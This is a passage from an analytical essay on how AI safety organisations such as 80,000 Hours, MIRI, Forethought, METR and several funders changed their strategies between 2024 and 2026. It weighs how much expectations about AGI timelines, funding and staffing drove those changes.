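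Some work that looks slow may also be useful when time is short. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that a research programme people could never finish in time may still be worth starting, because a later AI could continue it. Without such programmes, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Hobbhahn raises the similar possibility that researchers might spend the remaining time writing a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out.

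Chen and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. In 30 runs, they told agents to start from a researcher's idea, and these agents did no better than those that chose their own direction. But the tasks had clear scores and a large published literature to learn from. An unfinished programme might help more on questions that lack both.

Other critics object to changing strategy whenever a new model shifts the forecasts. They prefer to campaign for measures that would help on almost any timeline, such as a pause. This makes sense for a campaigner who can keep asking for the same thing, but less so for someone choosing between a two-year security project and a five-year doctoral programme. Waiting also has a drawback if timelines turn out to be long, because some work takes many years to produce results. Forethought's examples are building an AI safety community in China and helping junior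 politicians who may later hold important offices.

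## Case reports: AI safety groups that changed course

Several AI safety groups changed their strategy between 2024 and 2026, and most published their reasons. Short timelines were often only one among those reasons. The published statements are good evidence of what a group expected, what it gave up and the order of events, but poor evidence that the change was wise, because nobody can see how the group would have done otherwise.

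### 80,000 Hours bets on AGI

80,000 Hours changed course mainly because of timelines. It had advised people on careers in many fields, though it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. On 20 March 2025 it announced, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It called AGI by 2030 "plausible", and said this was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also argued that people could still influence AGI before laws and norms were in place, and that it had too few researchers and writers to cover AI well alongside everything else.

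80,000 Hours said it would now do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and less to build the effective altruism community. Its old articles and podcasts would stay online, and its job board would still list jobs outside AI, but more selectively. It also went ahead with a general career guide, which was nearly finished and had a publisher.

Some readers disliked how 80,000 Hours had made the decision. The post *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* argued that the change might be justified but had involved too little transparency and consultation. Another critic said 80,000 Hours was treating the question of how to do the most good as settled. Koehler, who works there, replied that organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate goal.

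80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" and promised to work out which signs would show that the strategy was wrong. A commenter, untanglerfish, wanted a firmer promise. For example, 80,000 Hours could commit to returning to its broader focus if AI investment fell below a stated amount, or if models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. That would be more useful than a general willingness to reconsider, because an organisation that has hired people for AI work can easily explain away disappointing evidence.

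80,000 Hours' bet required only that AGI by 2030 be plausible, not probable. Lifland's median forecast for an automated coder moved to 2032 that December, but that still left a substantial chance of an earlier date, so the group had no strong reason to change back.

Money might also have influenced the decision. The encyclopedia article *80,000 Hours* lists Coefficient Giving as the group's largest funder, with more than $20 million in donations up to 2025. A group that relies so heavily on one funder may drift towards that funder's priorities. But 80,000 Hours had already ranked AI first for nine years, and its announcement gives no sign of pressure from funders.

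Little is known about the results. Forethought reports that its research was one of the main influences on a new 80,000 Hours ranking of problems, which puts extreme concentration of power second. The change therefore affected what 80,000 Hours recommends, but it would take years to learn whether readers then took more useful jobs.

### MIRI gives up on solving alignment in time

Timelines explain less of MIRI's change, although it looks similar. MIRI had also changed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. In 2017 it began a large push into more engineering-heavy research. By December 2020 its leaders had too little hope in this work to keep it as their main focus,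 and Nate Soares wrote that it had "largely failed". MIRI started cutting back its research around then, two years before ChatGPT appeared.

MIRI (2024) announced in January that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If they weren't ready to, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later.

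The main reasons it gave were that it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public and officials had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. An article by Yudkowsky was the most-read page on *Time*'s website for a week. At a Senate forum on AI, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was.

In the announcement, MIRI also reports a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023. Their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away, or about 2032, and one researcher's was 52 years. The median is later than many of the forecasts behind other plans in this debate. GPT-4 had made some of the researchers more pessimistic, but MIRI says it already had short timelines before then.

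When MIRI says that alignment research is too slow, it is comparing the research with the speed of AI progress. If alignment needs another fifty years of work, researchers will finish too late whether AGI arrives in nine years or thirty, so a shorter timeline doesn't affect whether they should continue. If alignment needs fifteen years, the date of AGI determines whether they can finish in time. MIRI's leaders seem closer to the first case. Soares and Yudkowsky even wanted people to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI hoped for a halt lasting "a very long time". A group mainly worried about AGI arriving a few years early could have asked for a few extra years.

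Pessimism about alignment best explains why MIRI gave up its main research, and the change in public opinion explains what it did instead. A lack of money explains neither decision. MIRI (2024) expected to have $16 million in reserve at the end of the year, enough for just over two years, and worried that donors who had paid for alignment research might not pay for communications.

### What MIRI lost and gained

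Timelines did contribute to MIRI's later decision to part ways with its Agent Foundations team, which studied the theory of how intelligent agents reason and make decisions. MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the team would leave at the end of the month. As AI advanced, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both.

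In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024), a member of the team, wrote that the decision process, and then grant applications and job-hunting, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. In August he still had no funding. He mainly studied when an AI that can rewrite itself would choose to keep its safety properties. He planned to continue this research, so the field didn't lose his expertise.

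One reader of the newsletter asked what a pause would be for if not this kind of research. Someone from MIRI replied that the team's existence was good for the world, but that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in its work to keep supporting it. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking to the team concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

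The January announcement had already included a dissent by a member of MIRI's staff, who accepted a short-term push on policy but thought MIRI's real strength was research. This person wanted MIRI to do technical work that regulators could use, such as research on safety standards, and to aim its arguments at government scientists and decision-makers in AI companies. Commenters on the announcement worried that people hired for their mathematical ability might not be good at politics. One predicted that MIRI would gain no political influence and would discourage others from doing technical research.

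MIRI's new strategy aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (Duleba, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reports that several members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking. It also says it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence, and that the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned.

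By late 2026 some politicians were calling for a pause. MIRI may have contributed to this, but so may the summer's hacking incidents, METR's findings at Anthropic and Christiano's warning. We can't tell how much each contributed.

The fear about donors proved mostly unfounded. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its December fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including matching funds, short of its $6 million target. About 350 people gave. Early in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune backs Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. These two gifts make up nearly four-fifths of the combined total, so the total is better evidence of support from two wealthy people than of broad support. MIRI's spending hardly changed. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, compared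 with $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024.

### New organisations

Other people changed direction by starting a new organization. Forethought began in mid-2024, using what remained of the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research to set up its operations. MacAskill was involved in both. When Forethought introduced itself in March 2025, it thought AI research would most likely be largely automated within two to eight years, and said society wasn't prepared for the changes that might follow. It chose to work mainly on problems other than alignment, such as AI-enabled coups and the rights of digital beings, because it thought fewer people were studying them.

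Timelines are central to Forethought's stated case, but a range of two to eight years allows for slow progress, and some of its work would also be worth doing later. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists research on how to govern space and on whether people should leave some decisions to future generations, alongside more urgent work with AI companies to prevent power grabs. The group had planned to stay small, and its basic budget for 2026 was $4.1 million for about 13 full-time staff.

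The AI Futures Project exists mainly because Kokotajlo lost trust in OpenAI. He left the company in 2024 because, according to the project, he no longer believed it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He had also promised a sequel to his 2021 scenario, and Astral Codex Ten says that his job limited what he could publish. Short timelines made his concern about OpenAI more pressing, but someone who expected AGI in 2040 could have left for the same reason. In a funding request, the AI Futures Project asked donors to bet on its team and warned that it might adopt priorities it hadn't listed. This lets it adapt when its forecasts change, but makes it harder for donors to hold it to a plan.

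A few people moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work and builds simulated tasks for training AI agents. Besiroglu argued that full automation could bring great abundance and much higher living standards. Erdil and Barnett had also doubted that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would go very far. People who study the same trends can take opposite sides because the trends don't show how dangerous automation would be.

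### Adding work without dropping the old

METR avoided much of the disruption that MIRI went through. It had mainly evaluated individual models, but its *Progress Report* (2025), covering September to November, announced that it would also assess the risk of losing control of AI across each company and combine the results into public assessments of the industry. METR wrote that its evaluation of GPT-5 had been a big step forward and had inspired it to extend the approach. The report doesn't base the change on any date for AGI.

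METR continued its older work, writing longer tasks for its time horizon measurements, repeating its trial of AI coding tools with about 40 developers, and studying how well one AI can monitor another. It could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work.

The result is easier to see in METR's case than in the others. Its 2026 study covered all of Anthropic, and within days Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been met. But METR already had the necessary skills and contacts, so its success doesn't mean that a group with different skills should try the same thing.

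FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, also expanded without giving up its technical research. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and add a technical governance division. MIRI moved into governance too but parted with a research team. The two differed partly because FAR.AI still expected its technical research to pay off.

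Groups from outside the field were also joining. In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology announced a project on AI that improves itself, supported by an $875,000 grant in partnership with the Future of Life Institute (*IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI)*, 2026). A grant like this makes it hard to tell how much a group's own forecast influenced its decision and how much the available money did. Staff changes can also obscure why a group changed course. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) refocused its research in a year when it was also settling down after major leadership changes.

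### Funders expect a flood of money

In 2026 EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, announced that its Long-Term Future Fund was closing. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million. A new Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team, would take over much of its role.

EA Funds bases its reasoning on when money will arrive rather than when AGI will. It cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that people made rich by AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned charitable spending. There aren't enough organisations to use that much money well, and new ones take time to build, so the fund wants to make small early grants. The fund, which started with only about $1 million, expects most grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal.

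Coefficient Giving funded a wider range of work. It has a team for projects that assume short timelines, but it also sped up its spending on a cause unrelated to them. It raised its 2026 funding for the charities recommended by GiveWell, which works mainly on global health, from $175 million to $1 billion. It described this as a one-off increase, made because it expected much more money from itself and other donors in future. A funder this large can support both AGI preparation and global health, while a small organisation usually has to choose.

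### When many groups move together

A group has a strong case for changing course when its old plan can no longer work. If it thinks its research will finish ten years too late, continuing out of loyalty helps nobody. Concentrating on one problem can also make a small group better at it, and people who act before laws and habits are settled may have more influence than those who arrive later.

But each group tends to assume that others will cover what it drops. 80,000 Hours said that other causes would become more neglected, and suggested that someone start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear weapons. The Transformative AI Fund, which might have seemed a likely funder, said that for now it would support work on those risks only where they overlap with AI. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they leave a gap that neither organisation intended.

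The groups also share funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports both MIRI and the AI Futures Project. Moskovitz's money goes directly to MIRI and, through Coefficient Giving, to 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving also recommends Forethought to other donors. When several of these groups move towards a two-year timeline for AGI, they may be reading the same forecasts and applying to the same few people for money, rather than reaching the same conclusion independently.

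Working faster may also exhaust staff, though there is little evidence of this in the public statements. Demski wrote that he felt somewhat burned out, but he blamed years of secretive research, not a rush to meet a deadline. 80,000 Hours said it wanted a faster-moving culture. Suppose a team of ten works hard enough to do the work of twelve, and three of them quit after two years. The extra work is worthwhile if the important decisions come within those two years, but if they come after six, the team will have spent much of the remaining time hiring and training replacements.

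How much a group loses if AGI arrives later than expected also depends on how easily it can return to its earlier work. METR could drop its company-wide assessments and still have its older measurements. 80,000 Hours kept its old articles, but it would have to update them and win back readers who had gone elsewhere for advice. MIRI would find it hardest to return to its old research, because the Agent Foundations team has left. But a delay would hurt MIRI's new work least, since an international halt would take years to negotiate and MIRI would want one whether AGI was three or fifteen years away.
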